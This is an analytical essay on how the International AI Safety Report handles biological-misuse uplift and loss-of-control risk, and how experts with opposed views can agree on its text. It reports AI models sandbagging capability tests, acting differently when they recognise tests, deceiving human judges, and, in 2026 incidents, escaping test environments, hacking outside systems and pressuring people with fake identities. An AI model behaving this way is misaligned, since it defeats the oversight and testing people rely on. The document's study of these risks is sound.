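The dispute is about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. They report that some experts think novices still face serious barriers to acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. A sceptic who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's general thesis would expect a model to do very well on a virology exam but make much less difference in a laboratory.

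Sceptics have also pressed for better evidence, which is not the same as denying the risk. Rishi Bommasani, who has written with Kapoor and Narayanan, helped develop a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found that no single developer's report met the standard's criteria.

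#### Knowledge and planning

AI models almost certainly contain a great deal of biological knowledge. The research group Epoch AI found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on harder problems from eight sets of tests, all on a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

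Planning an attack on paper is closer to the real danger. In an early trial by the research organisation RAND, access to the models of summer 2023 made no statistically significant difference to the quality of plans. Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues report a 2.53-fold uplift. Bengio and colleagues called the help substantial but wanted larger studies to confirm the results.

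A much larger study did not find the same effect in biology, though it used a different model and stricter criteria. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan.

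Only the radiological plans met this standard. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of biology cases and 69% of chemistry cases, but found no material uplift in either field. Competent help and the removal of an obstacle therefore need to be separate premises. Nobody carried out the written plans, so the experts had to estimate whether each one would have worked.

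#### Work in a laboratory

OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties but, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains, it remained unclear whether novices could use such help in a laboratory. The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety filters, so the result does not depend on whether safeguards work.

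Only four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A sceptic can point out that this range includes no benefit, while a takeover-concerned expert can reply that it also includes a doubling and that the models are now more than a year old.

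The participants' experience gives the sceptic some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but they cannot give a beginner hands-on experience.

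#### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. Hong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues used ordinary internet access as the baseline. Anthropic said in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the developer's new model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, among novices planning how to reconstruct a virus. The result was not statistically significant.

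Each baseline has a weakness. If developers compare every new model with the previous one, each release can add little risk while the total grows large. If they always compare new models with the tools of 2023, they can see that growth, but they may count help that people could already get elsewhere as risk from the new model. A sceptic and a takeover-concerned expert could accept every number in a trial and still disagree about the marginal risk because they chose different baselines.

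#### Severity and general capability

Experts concerned about takeover respond to the disappointing results with novices by arguing that misuse can do more harm as models become more capable in general. On this view, a trial with last year's models provides little evidence about next year's risk. In his note to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence for risks such as cyber and biological attacks.

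The reply is stronger when it concerns experts. A model that helps novices reproduce a known pathogen increases the number of people who could attack, while helping trained scientists develop a new one could make the worst attack more severe. A trial with beginners cannot detect that second risk. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The 12 who used the model did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Their protocols still contained an average of 4.3 out of 18 possible critical failures, each of which would have ruined the procedure, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

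Two months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It based this partly on a harmless exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Every team had the model, and two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. But in a separate trial, five teams constructed catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 could substitute for the world's leading specialists. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

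The sceptic can accept this reply. Greater capability can make misuse more dangerous even if AI never has goals of its own, and the sceptic can still expect laboratories, suppliers and governments to stop most attempts. The two readers disagree about how much of the danger depends on the model and how much depends on everything else a person needs to cause harm.

Trials can at least narrow that disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results of Hong and colleagues' trial and one another's estimates.

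## How the reports word the risk of losing control

No edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a number for the chance of people losing control of AI. The reports describe scenarios, note that experts disagree about them, and say that current systems are not capable enough to bring them about. Sceptics and people who fear a takeover can both endorse a section written this way. The wording has changed in every edition, though, and even small changes could lose the support of either group.

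### Changes between the editions

The May 2024 interim report by Bengio and other contributors described "potential future scenarios" in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even if the agents are clearly causing harm. The January 2025 report called these scenarios "hypothetical" and removed harm from the definition, which now covered AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The summary of the February 2026 edition kept this definition but left out the word "hypothetical".

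| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the summary | "potential future scenarios" | "hypothetical future scenarios" | "scenarios" |
| Expert views of the likelihood | Implausible; likely; "low-likelihood" but severe | Implausible; likely; "modest-likelihood" but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
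| Current systems | "no significant loss of control risk" | "not capable of undermining human control" | "early signs of relevant capabilities", but too weak |
| New evidence since the previous edition | None (first edition) | Modest advances in planning, programming and evading oversight | Models more often recognise tests and find loopholes in them |

Two short updates appeared between the full editions. In the October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) discussed loss of control under the heading "Monitoring and controllability". They reported early research in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. They wrote that this "potentially raises the risk" of people losing control of AI systems after deployment, but most of the evidence came from laboratories. In the November update, which was about safeguards,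 Bengio did not assess how likely loss of control is.

The changes point in different directions. Without "hypothetical", the 2026 summary sounds more worrying. However, Bengio and colleagues still call the scenarios "hypothesised" in the section itself, so the shorter definition in the summary may only reflect tighter editing. In January 2025 they also gave the experts who think loss of control likely a separate clause, but a year later they put these experts in the same clause as everyone who thinks the risk large enough to deserve attention.

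The 2026 summary also doesn't mention that experts disagree about this risk. A policymaker who reads only the summary learns that economists disagree about jobs, but not that AI experts disagree about loss of control. The wording about current systems changed in a similar way. Both earlier summaries reported a "broad consensus" that current systems don't pose this risk, whereas in 2026 Bengio and colleagues assert it themselves: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

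Their next sentence, about models that recognise tests, makes that denial harder to support, because such models could have dangerous capabilities that go undetected. Developers and outside evaluators rely largely on tests to learn what a system can do. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

### Five types of sentence

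Nearly all the sentences about loss of control fall into five types: direct claims about AI, reports that experts disagree, conditionals, shared denials and statements that evidence is missing. A reader who accepts one of these sentences commits to something different depending on its type.

Most of the direct claims concern what existing systems did in experiments. In January 2025, Bengio described a study in which people had little time to judge summaries written by an AI system. As the system learned from their feedback, its summaries became more convincing and less accurate, and often included fake quotations that the judges believed to be real. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Other researchers can repeat such experiments, and people can accept the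 results whatever they think about AI takeover.

Conditionals let the writers discuss the future without predicting it. Bengio wrote in January 2025 that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that if progress is slower, this is unlikely. Readers could accept both statements whatever pace of progress they expected. The advances of 2026 have made rapid progress harder for sceptics to dismiss, but even for that case Bengio claimed only that AI might gain these capabilities.

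Another conditional claim comes from mathematical models of AI systems that pursue goals. The models suggest that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goals, those goals will tend to favour undermining human control. This is because an overseer might interfere, so most goals are easier to achieve without one. One researcher gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off.

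Bengio noted that some key models assume, for simplicity, that all the ways a system might generalise from its training are equally likely. Researchers also cannot directly observe the "goals" of a general-purpose model. A sceptic can therefore accept the mathematics but doubt that it describes any real system, while an expert worried about AI takeover can see it as a reason to expect trouble from systems that do pursue goals.

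In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors judged that the risk of losing control of the systems then known "appears negligible". Experts concerned about AI takeover could agree because they mainly feared later systems, and sceptics could agree because they doubted the danger from later systems as well. The agreement covers only "current" systems, so the experts have to reach it again each time the systems improve.

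Experts who disagree about the risk can also easily agree that evidence is missing. In May 2024 there was no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is. In January 2025, Bengio listed open questions, such as which capabilities loss of control would require and whether alignment becomes easier or harder as systems improve. He thought evidence from independent evaluators was especially valuable, because economic incentives may bias what companies find out about their own products. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence, but still not enough to determine whether the behaviour of current systems would develop into a loss of control.

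People who agree that evidence is missing can draw opposite conclusions. A sceptic may see the gap as a reason not to impose burdensome restrictions, while someone who fears a takeover may think developers should first have to show that their systems are safe. Governments can act early on weak evidence or wait for better evidence until it may be too late, a choice the reports call the evidence dilemma.

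### What "experts disagree" means

Suppose one expert believes that AI systems will probably escape human control, and another believes that they will not. The sentence "experts disagree about whether AI systems will escape human control" is true whichever of them is right. It describes what experts believe, and their own disagreement is evidence for it, so both can sign it without changing their views.

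The sentence is still useful to a policymaker because it shows that neither a confident forecast of disaster nor a confident dismissal represents the whole field. Bengio and colleagues also trace the dispute to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment, so governments can see what research might narrow it. The experts who think the risk is unlikely but severe give governments a reason to prepare even if the dispute isn't settled, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

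Policymakers cannot tell from the reports' wording how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean three people or three hundred. Giving each view a clause of similar length may also suggest that the camps are similar in size, which could make either one seem larger or smaller than it is. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research".

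In the January 2025 summary, Bengio asked how likely loss of control was "within the next several years". Someone who thinks AGI is decades away might call that implausible and still take the long-term danger seriously. The corresponding passages of the interim report and the 2026 edition give no time frame, so readers have to choose their own.

### The IPCC's likelihood scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns probabilities to the terms it uses for likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how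 well it agrees.

Bengio and his co-writers don't assign probability ranges to the words they use for loss of control. Two experts who both put the chance at 10% could fall into different groups if one calls that a modest likelihood and the other calls it implausible. Two others could both call the outcome likely while one means 55% and the other 95%. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the change from "low-likelihood" in 2024 to "modest-likelihood" in 2025 reflects greater concern.

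The series does give numerical ranges elsewhere. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective by 2027, and gave the range for those words as 95% to 100%. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for progress up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. None of these forecasts or scenarios gives a probability for loss of control.

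Adopting the IPCC's likelihood scale would not be enough to produce a single estimate of the risk of losing control. Each term on that scale expresses a judgement that a team of authors has reached together, and no single term could cover experts whose views range from "implausible" to "likely". A single probability range would be a direct claim about AI that at least one side would probably reject. The writers could instead survey contributors about a defined outcome by a set date and publish the spread of their estimates. This would still report disagreement, but much more informatively.

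### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training and in August announced new protocols to avoid losing control of models during training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, remained on hold.

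In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. It paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguished this from OpenAI's case because Anthropic's models did not technically escape their test environment, since somebody had accidentally given them internet access.

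Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. In one case, an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had internet access by design.

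OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The protocols Fortune described in August had included stricter security standards for training and more monitoring.

On 23 September, three days into that pause, Bengio published his speech to the UN Security Council. He said agents from leading companies had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' statements were a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had validated the behaviour. He called the dangers "real and imminent".

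Bengio's speech differs in tone from the report he chairs. In February, he and his colleagues wrote that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". New evidence had appeared by the time he spoke, and the dangers he described also included misuse and concentrated power. The speech was also his own, while the report synthesises research and does not necessarily represent the views of its chair.

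### Early loss of control or contained failure

People who see the incidents as an early loss of control can point out that the agents acted against instructions, hid some of what they had done, and in OpenAI's case reached companies that had no part in the test. A catastrophic loss of control would involve the same kinds of behaviour in a system that people could no longer stop. On this reading, the harm was small because the agents' abilities were limited, and those abilities are growing.

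The other reading starts from the test conditions. Developers had turned safeguards off, and Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake or by design. The companies discovered and disclosed what had happened, and paused work while they improved security. Engineers in other fields also learn from failures in testing. A sceptic can add that the companies slowed down when they had reason to, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of business incentives.

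Internet access explains how Anthropic's models could reach other systems, but not why they took actions that nobody had authorised. The mistake is also a problem for sceptics who rely on people to limit what an AI system can reach, because here people failed to do so. OpenAI's case fits the description "contained failure" least well, since its models broke out of their containment. A month after the company announced its new protocols, another model gained internet access. This could show that the protocols were inadequate or that OpenAI had become readier to stop, depending on how the company discovered the access and how far the model got.

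Interpreting these incidents as early loss of control also has a weakness, because it assumes that the same behaviour will continue in more capable systems and become harder to stop. Developers might instead learn from the incidents how to prevent it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say how today's behaviour would scale, and a few incidents in unusual tests do not settle that question.

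Part of the dispute is about how to define loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count an event as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". None of the reported incidents clearly meets that standard, since both companies were able to halt their work afterwards. But the October 2025 update defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour. By that definition, control lapsed whenever agents were attacking outside systems without their developer's knowledge, even briefly.

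The choice of definition matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most capable models must report. A narrow definition could leave out most of the cases regulators might learn from, while a broad one could put an agent with the wrong internet settings in the same category as a catastrophe. In his speech, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them.

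### The shared denial after the incidents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, also says that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". It cites the International AI Safety Report for this point, so it is not independent confirmation. That report considered only evidence published before December 2025, and so did not take account of the summer's incidents or the models involved. The Singapore Consensus also describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

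Some of the reasons for the denial have weakened. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour, in specific laboratory settings, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They added that agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Since then, agents have learned to complete much longer tasks, and some have compromised real companies' systems.

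Other reasons may still hold. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues cited, models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to other computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Breaking out of a test environment is evidence of only one of the abilities that a lasting loss of control would require.

One developer has already moved from denying a risk to saying it lacks the evidence to rule it out, although only for cyberattacks. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that OpenAI made such an announcement before releasing its Astra model. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls "Critical", at which a model could attack sophisticated defences on its own, without being told how. The story also mentions the UK AI Security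 Institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to put pressure on people. Cyberattack skills and persuasion both matter for loss of control, but neither would be enough without the other abilities.

Sceptics and experts concerned about AI takeover could still agree on the narrower claim that no AI system has permanently escaped human control in the incidents reported so far. Incident reports can confirm or refute that claim, whereas the denial in the 2026 summary is about what current systems can do, which becomes harder to establish as models get better at recognising tests.

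## Agreement on a text without agreement on reasons

Hinton and Narayanan are both senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although they disagree about the danger of AI escaping human control. The terms on which they contributed determine what a reader can infer from seeing both names on the list.

### What contributors agreed to

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the drafting rules in February 2024. As chair, Bengio makes the final decision on the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the exact wording. Writers and senior advisers receive "shared credit as contributors", which is weaker than endorsement, so they can be credited even if they disagree with parts of the report.

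Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, can dissent more openly. The chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and the chair decides if that fails. A member who still disagrees with the near-final draft can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't offer this option to writers or senior advisers, so we can't infer that Hinton or Narayanan agreed with everything because neither has a printed objection.

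Bengio printed objections from only one panel member in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak no matter what anyone did. He also wanted future editions to assess AI's effects on education and democratic processes, and he considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. He recorded no objection to the three categories or to the inclusion of loss of control. Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its table of contents.

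The published procedures covered the interim report and the first full edition. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for 2026. The writing team jointly had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". The chair had ultimate responsibility, so the team's discretion mainly meant independence from governments and companies. The panel provided only technical feedback.

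The disclaimers at the front further weaken the link between contributors and text. In January 2025, as in the interim report, Bengio stated that the report "does not represent" the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. Taken literally, this would mean that the text he oversaw didn't represent his own views. The wording in the 2026 disclaimer is "does not necessarily represent", which allows for contributors who agree with the whole text but doesn't identify them.

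Contributing to the AI report therefore differs from signing an open letter, where signatories vouch for the text and readers can hold them to it. A UK government press release named the IPCC as one inspiration for the report's drafting principles. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, but the published rules for the AI report contain no such step.

### Believing and accepting

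People can accept a claim as a premise for joint work without believing it. The political philosopher John Rawls gives a historical example in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). Thomas Hobbes wanted to persuade the warring factions of seventeenth-century England to obey a sovereign, and he argued from the premise that people act out of self-interest. On Rawls's reading, Hobbes did not think this premise was true, but he thought it accurate enough for his purposes and saw no other common ground from which to argue.

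Rawls wanted citizens to justify their institutions to one another from premises they all recognise "as true, or as reasonable for the purpose of reaching a working agreement". Recognising a premise as reasonable for that purpose is a form of acceptance.

People should hold the same beliefs in every setting, but they can accept a premise in one setting and set it aside in another. So Hinton can warn of human extinction in an interview and still advise on a report that makes much more cautious claims. Narayanan can argue in his essays that people will keep control of AI and still accept a chapter that treats the question as open.

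Contributors to a scientific text need to believe its factual statements, or at least think them fair, because they would mislead readers if they let stand a result they thought was false. They have more freedom over emphasis, order and classification, so categories are easier to accept than forecasts. A contributor can accept a discussion of AI takeover under "malfunctions" without believing that a takeover really is one, as long as she finds the heading tolerable.

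The published documents don't record which contributors believed each sentence and which merely accepted it. The earlier comparison of two invented readers showed only what a sceptic and an expert worried about AI takeover could endorse, not what any real contributor did endorse. Four theories of how people cooperate despite deep disagreement offer another way to approach the text, because each predicts different things in it.

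### Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

Suppose a city forbids a man to hand out religious leaflets in a park. One judge thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while another thinks it protects their dignity. Both can rule for him on the narrow ground that the city lets shops hand out advertisements in the same place.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described agreements in which the participants accept a particular outcome, and relatively narrow reasons for it, without having to agree on any fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extended the idea from law to democratic discussion and quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ in their ultimate standard often agree about secondary aims.

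On this model, contributors should agree most firmly about particulars and leave out their deeper theories. The first expectation holds for much of the text. Contributors can agree that an agent trained to collect a coin went to the wrong place without agreeing about what this implies for superintelligence. Defining deception by its observable effects also replaces an abstraction with something more particular.

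The second expectation fails because the drafting rules require the writers to say where and why experts disagree, whereas Sunstein's judges don't mention the theories that divide them. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the rival views about loss of control and jobs.

Some of the agreement is also quite abstract. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on three core findings: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient. These resemble a different kind of incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but can still disagree about what it requires in a given case. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considered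 this kind of agreement crucial to making constitutions.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral doctrines. His answer was a conception of justice that they all affirm, each for moral reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A Christian might support freedom of religion because forced faith is worthless, and a follower of Kant because people should govern themselves by their own reason.

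Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests only on the parties' interests. Two churches that tolerate each other because neither can win a war have a modus vivendi, and it may end when one of them becomes stronger. An overlapping consensus should survive such a change because each side believes the arrangement is right.

If the International AI Safety Report rested on an overlapping consensus, its contributors would share a principle that each had moral reasons to affirm, and they would keep to it when circumstances changed. The one candidate for such a principle is in the 2026 introduction, where Bengio and colleagues write that contributors share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary for people to enjoy its benefits and limit its harms. A sceptic might affirm this because open discussion exposes exaggerated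 claims, while someone who fears an AI takeover might affirm it because such discussion could alert governments in time.

This principle covers much less than a conception of justice does. It concerns how people should discuss AI and leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who should decide.

Evidence about the agreement's stability is also limited. Narayanan, Russell and Varoquaux have advised on all three texts, while AI became far more capable and the report's scope narrowed. They may be committed to the shared discussion, or each may find it useful to have a say in the wording. An edition that clearly favoured one side would be a better test of their commitment.

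Support among governments has been less steady. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition, but is not among the countries listed in 2026. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts and declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the country objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

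### Boundary objects

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied cooperation at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment shapes evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators, few of whom shared that interest. An amateur might value a stuffed bird as a piece of California's wildlife worth preserving, while Grinnell valued it as evidence about a species and its habitat.

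In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) concluded from this case that consensus "is not necessary for cooperation". The participants worked together through boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A boundary object is loosely structured when the groups use it together and more tightly structured when one group uses it alone. Star and Griesemer distinguish four types, including the "coincident boundary". For example, two maps of California can have the same outline although one shows roads and the other shows habitats.

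Under this model, we would expect experts to share headings but set different priorities within them, and the three risk categories fit this well. Both sides recognise "malfunctions", but a sceptic may regard loss of control as a speculative section at the end of a chapter about unreliable software, while Hinton might see it as the main reason for having the chapter.

Star and Griesemer thought the museum also succeeded because Grinnell standardised its methods, with strict instructions for collecting and labelling specimens. Similarly, the report's glossary fixes the meaning of terms, and the 2026 edition has a cut-off date for evidence. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors put an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. Readers can discount those sources whether they suspect the companies of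 exaggerating what AI can do or of playing down its dangers.

Star later complained, in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), that many people who borrowed the concept had noticed only its flexibility. She insisted on two further components: how the object serves the groups' information and work needs, and the movement back and forth between its loose shared form and its tailored uses. A word is therefore not a boundary object just because everyone interprets it differently.

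The case is incomplete by this stricter standard. The categories organise the joint text, and a specialist on jobs can contribute to one part without taking a position on AI takeover. There is less evidence that sceptics and experts concerned about takeover use and refine the same categories in their own research.

The chair's power over the wording also fits this model poorly. According to the web essay *Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer contrasted boundary objects with ways of resolving conflict such as coercion, silencing and imposing one group's representation. Bengio can impose a wording, but he cannot stop contributors from publishing a different account elsewhere, as Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly done.

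### Deliberate ambiguity

Diplomats sometimes choose words that each side can interpret in its own favour. After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". A more precise text might not have passed, because Israel could read this one as allowing a partial withdrawal and Arab governments could read it as requiring a complete one.

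The main chapters of every edition of the International AI Safety Report openly describe contributors' disagreement about loss of control. This is nearly the opposite of reaching agreement by making the wording vaguest where contributors disagree most and leaving the disagreement out.

The three core findings of 2026 are closer to Resolution 242. Bengio and colleagues write that risk management is "insufficient" without saying, in that sentence, what it is insufficient for. An expert worried about AI takeover can take this to mean that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, while a sceptic can take it to mean that companies still can't stop chatbots from giving patients bad advice. Readers can likewise take "several risks" to mean the ones they already worry about.

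Brevity may explain this vagueness better than diplomacy. The more detailed parts of the text are more specific. In the summary, for instance, Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques do not reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The published rules and disclaimers contain no evidence that anyone chose the vaguer words to conceal a dispute, although drafts and reviewers' comments might.

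The concept of a boundary object best fits the categories, and Sunstein's model best fits many of the individual findings. The writers also present disagreement among experts, including their own contributors, as something policymakers need to know. This is the text's most unusual feature, and neither concept describes it.

### Stix and Maas's proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021) proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*, before the report existed. They were concerned about a divide between people who work on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who work on the long-term dangers of far more advanced systems. They thought this divide might come partly from the same dispute that separates sceptics from takeover-concerned experts, over whether today's failures are early warnings, though the two divides are not quite the same.

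They thought policymakers would take experts more seriously if the experts presented a united front than if they looked like competing interest groups. A public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 had left a lasting, oversimplified picture of nanotechnology. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s had agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

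Stix and Maas set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying dispute must appear relatively intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because there is too little time to work through it. Both sides must also share a practical issue that they urgently need to address.

The dispute over loss of control seems to meet the first condition, since three rounds of assessment have not resolved it. Whether the second condition holds depends on the risk. A sceptic who expects AI to change society over decades may consider fraud and cyberattacks urgent but not takeover.

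Stix and Maas discussed policies to protect citizens' autonomy from opaque technology that shapes what people see and value. People concerned with present harms might support such policies because of commercial surveillance, while those concerned with the distant future might fear that one generation could use AI to impose its values on every later one. Both groups could support the same transparency rules. Stix and Maas also suggested agreements on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

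They admitted several drawbacks:

- The agreement may be brittle. Because the parties never examine their differences, they don't know which future question will break it.
- It is a stopgap. By settling early on one policy, the parties may cut short a discussion that would have led them both to prefer another.
- It may settle only on vague principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages open argument about principles without producing a policy.

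They also conceded that their proposal takes for granted that AI issues are urgent and the disputes intractable, which other people might deny.

The International AI Safety Report reduces the first two dangers by describing the disagreements and listing the missing evidence. Experts can see some of the points where their agreement might break down, and each new edition reopens the discussion. The danger of vagueness remains, because a government can't tell what to do from a phrase like "improving but insufficient", even though it is more informative than "responsible AI development".

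Stix later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Maas was an informal reviewer. Carina Prunkl, whom they had thanked for comments on their paper, became one of the edition's two lead writers. But the interim report already had the three categories, and none of these people is listed among its contributors, so these connections are not evidence that the 2021 proposal shaped the categories.

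### A result or an agenda

A serious objection to applying Sunstein's model here is that the International AI Safety Report recommends no policy, and the UK government's 2024 rules required it to be neutral. A court, by contrast, must decide whether the man in the park may hand out his leaflets, and agreement among the judges settles the matter. According to this objection, the report's contributors share a list of topics and a body of evidence, which people can do without agreeing on any result. Stix and Maas wanted agreements tied to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests, and the report contains no such measures.

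A remark by Stephen Clare, the other lead writer in 2026, supports the objection. According to China Daily, he thought policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions". Agreeing to study a problem commits people to much less than agreeing on a solution.

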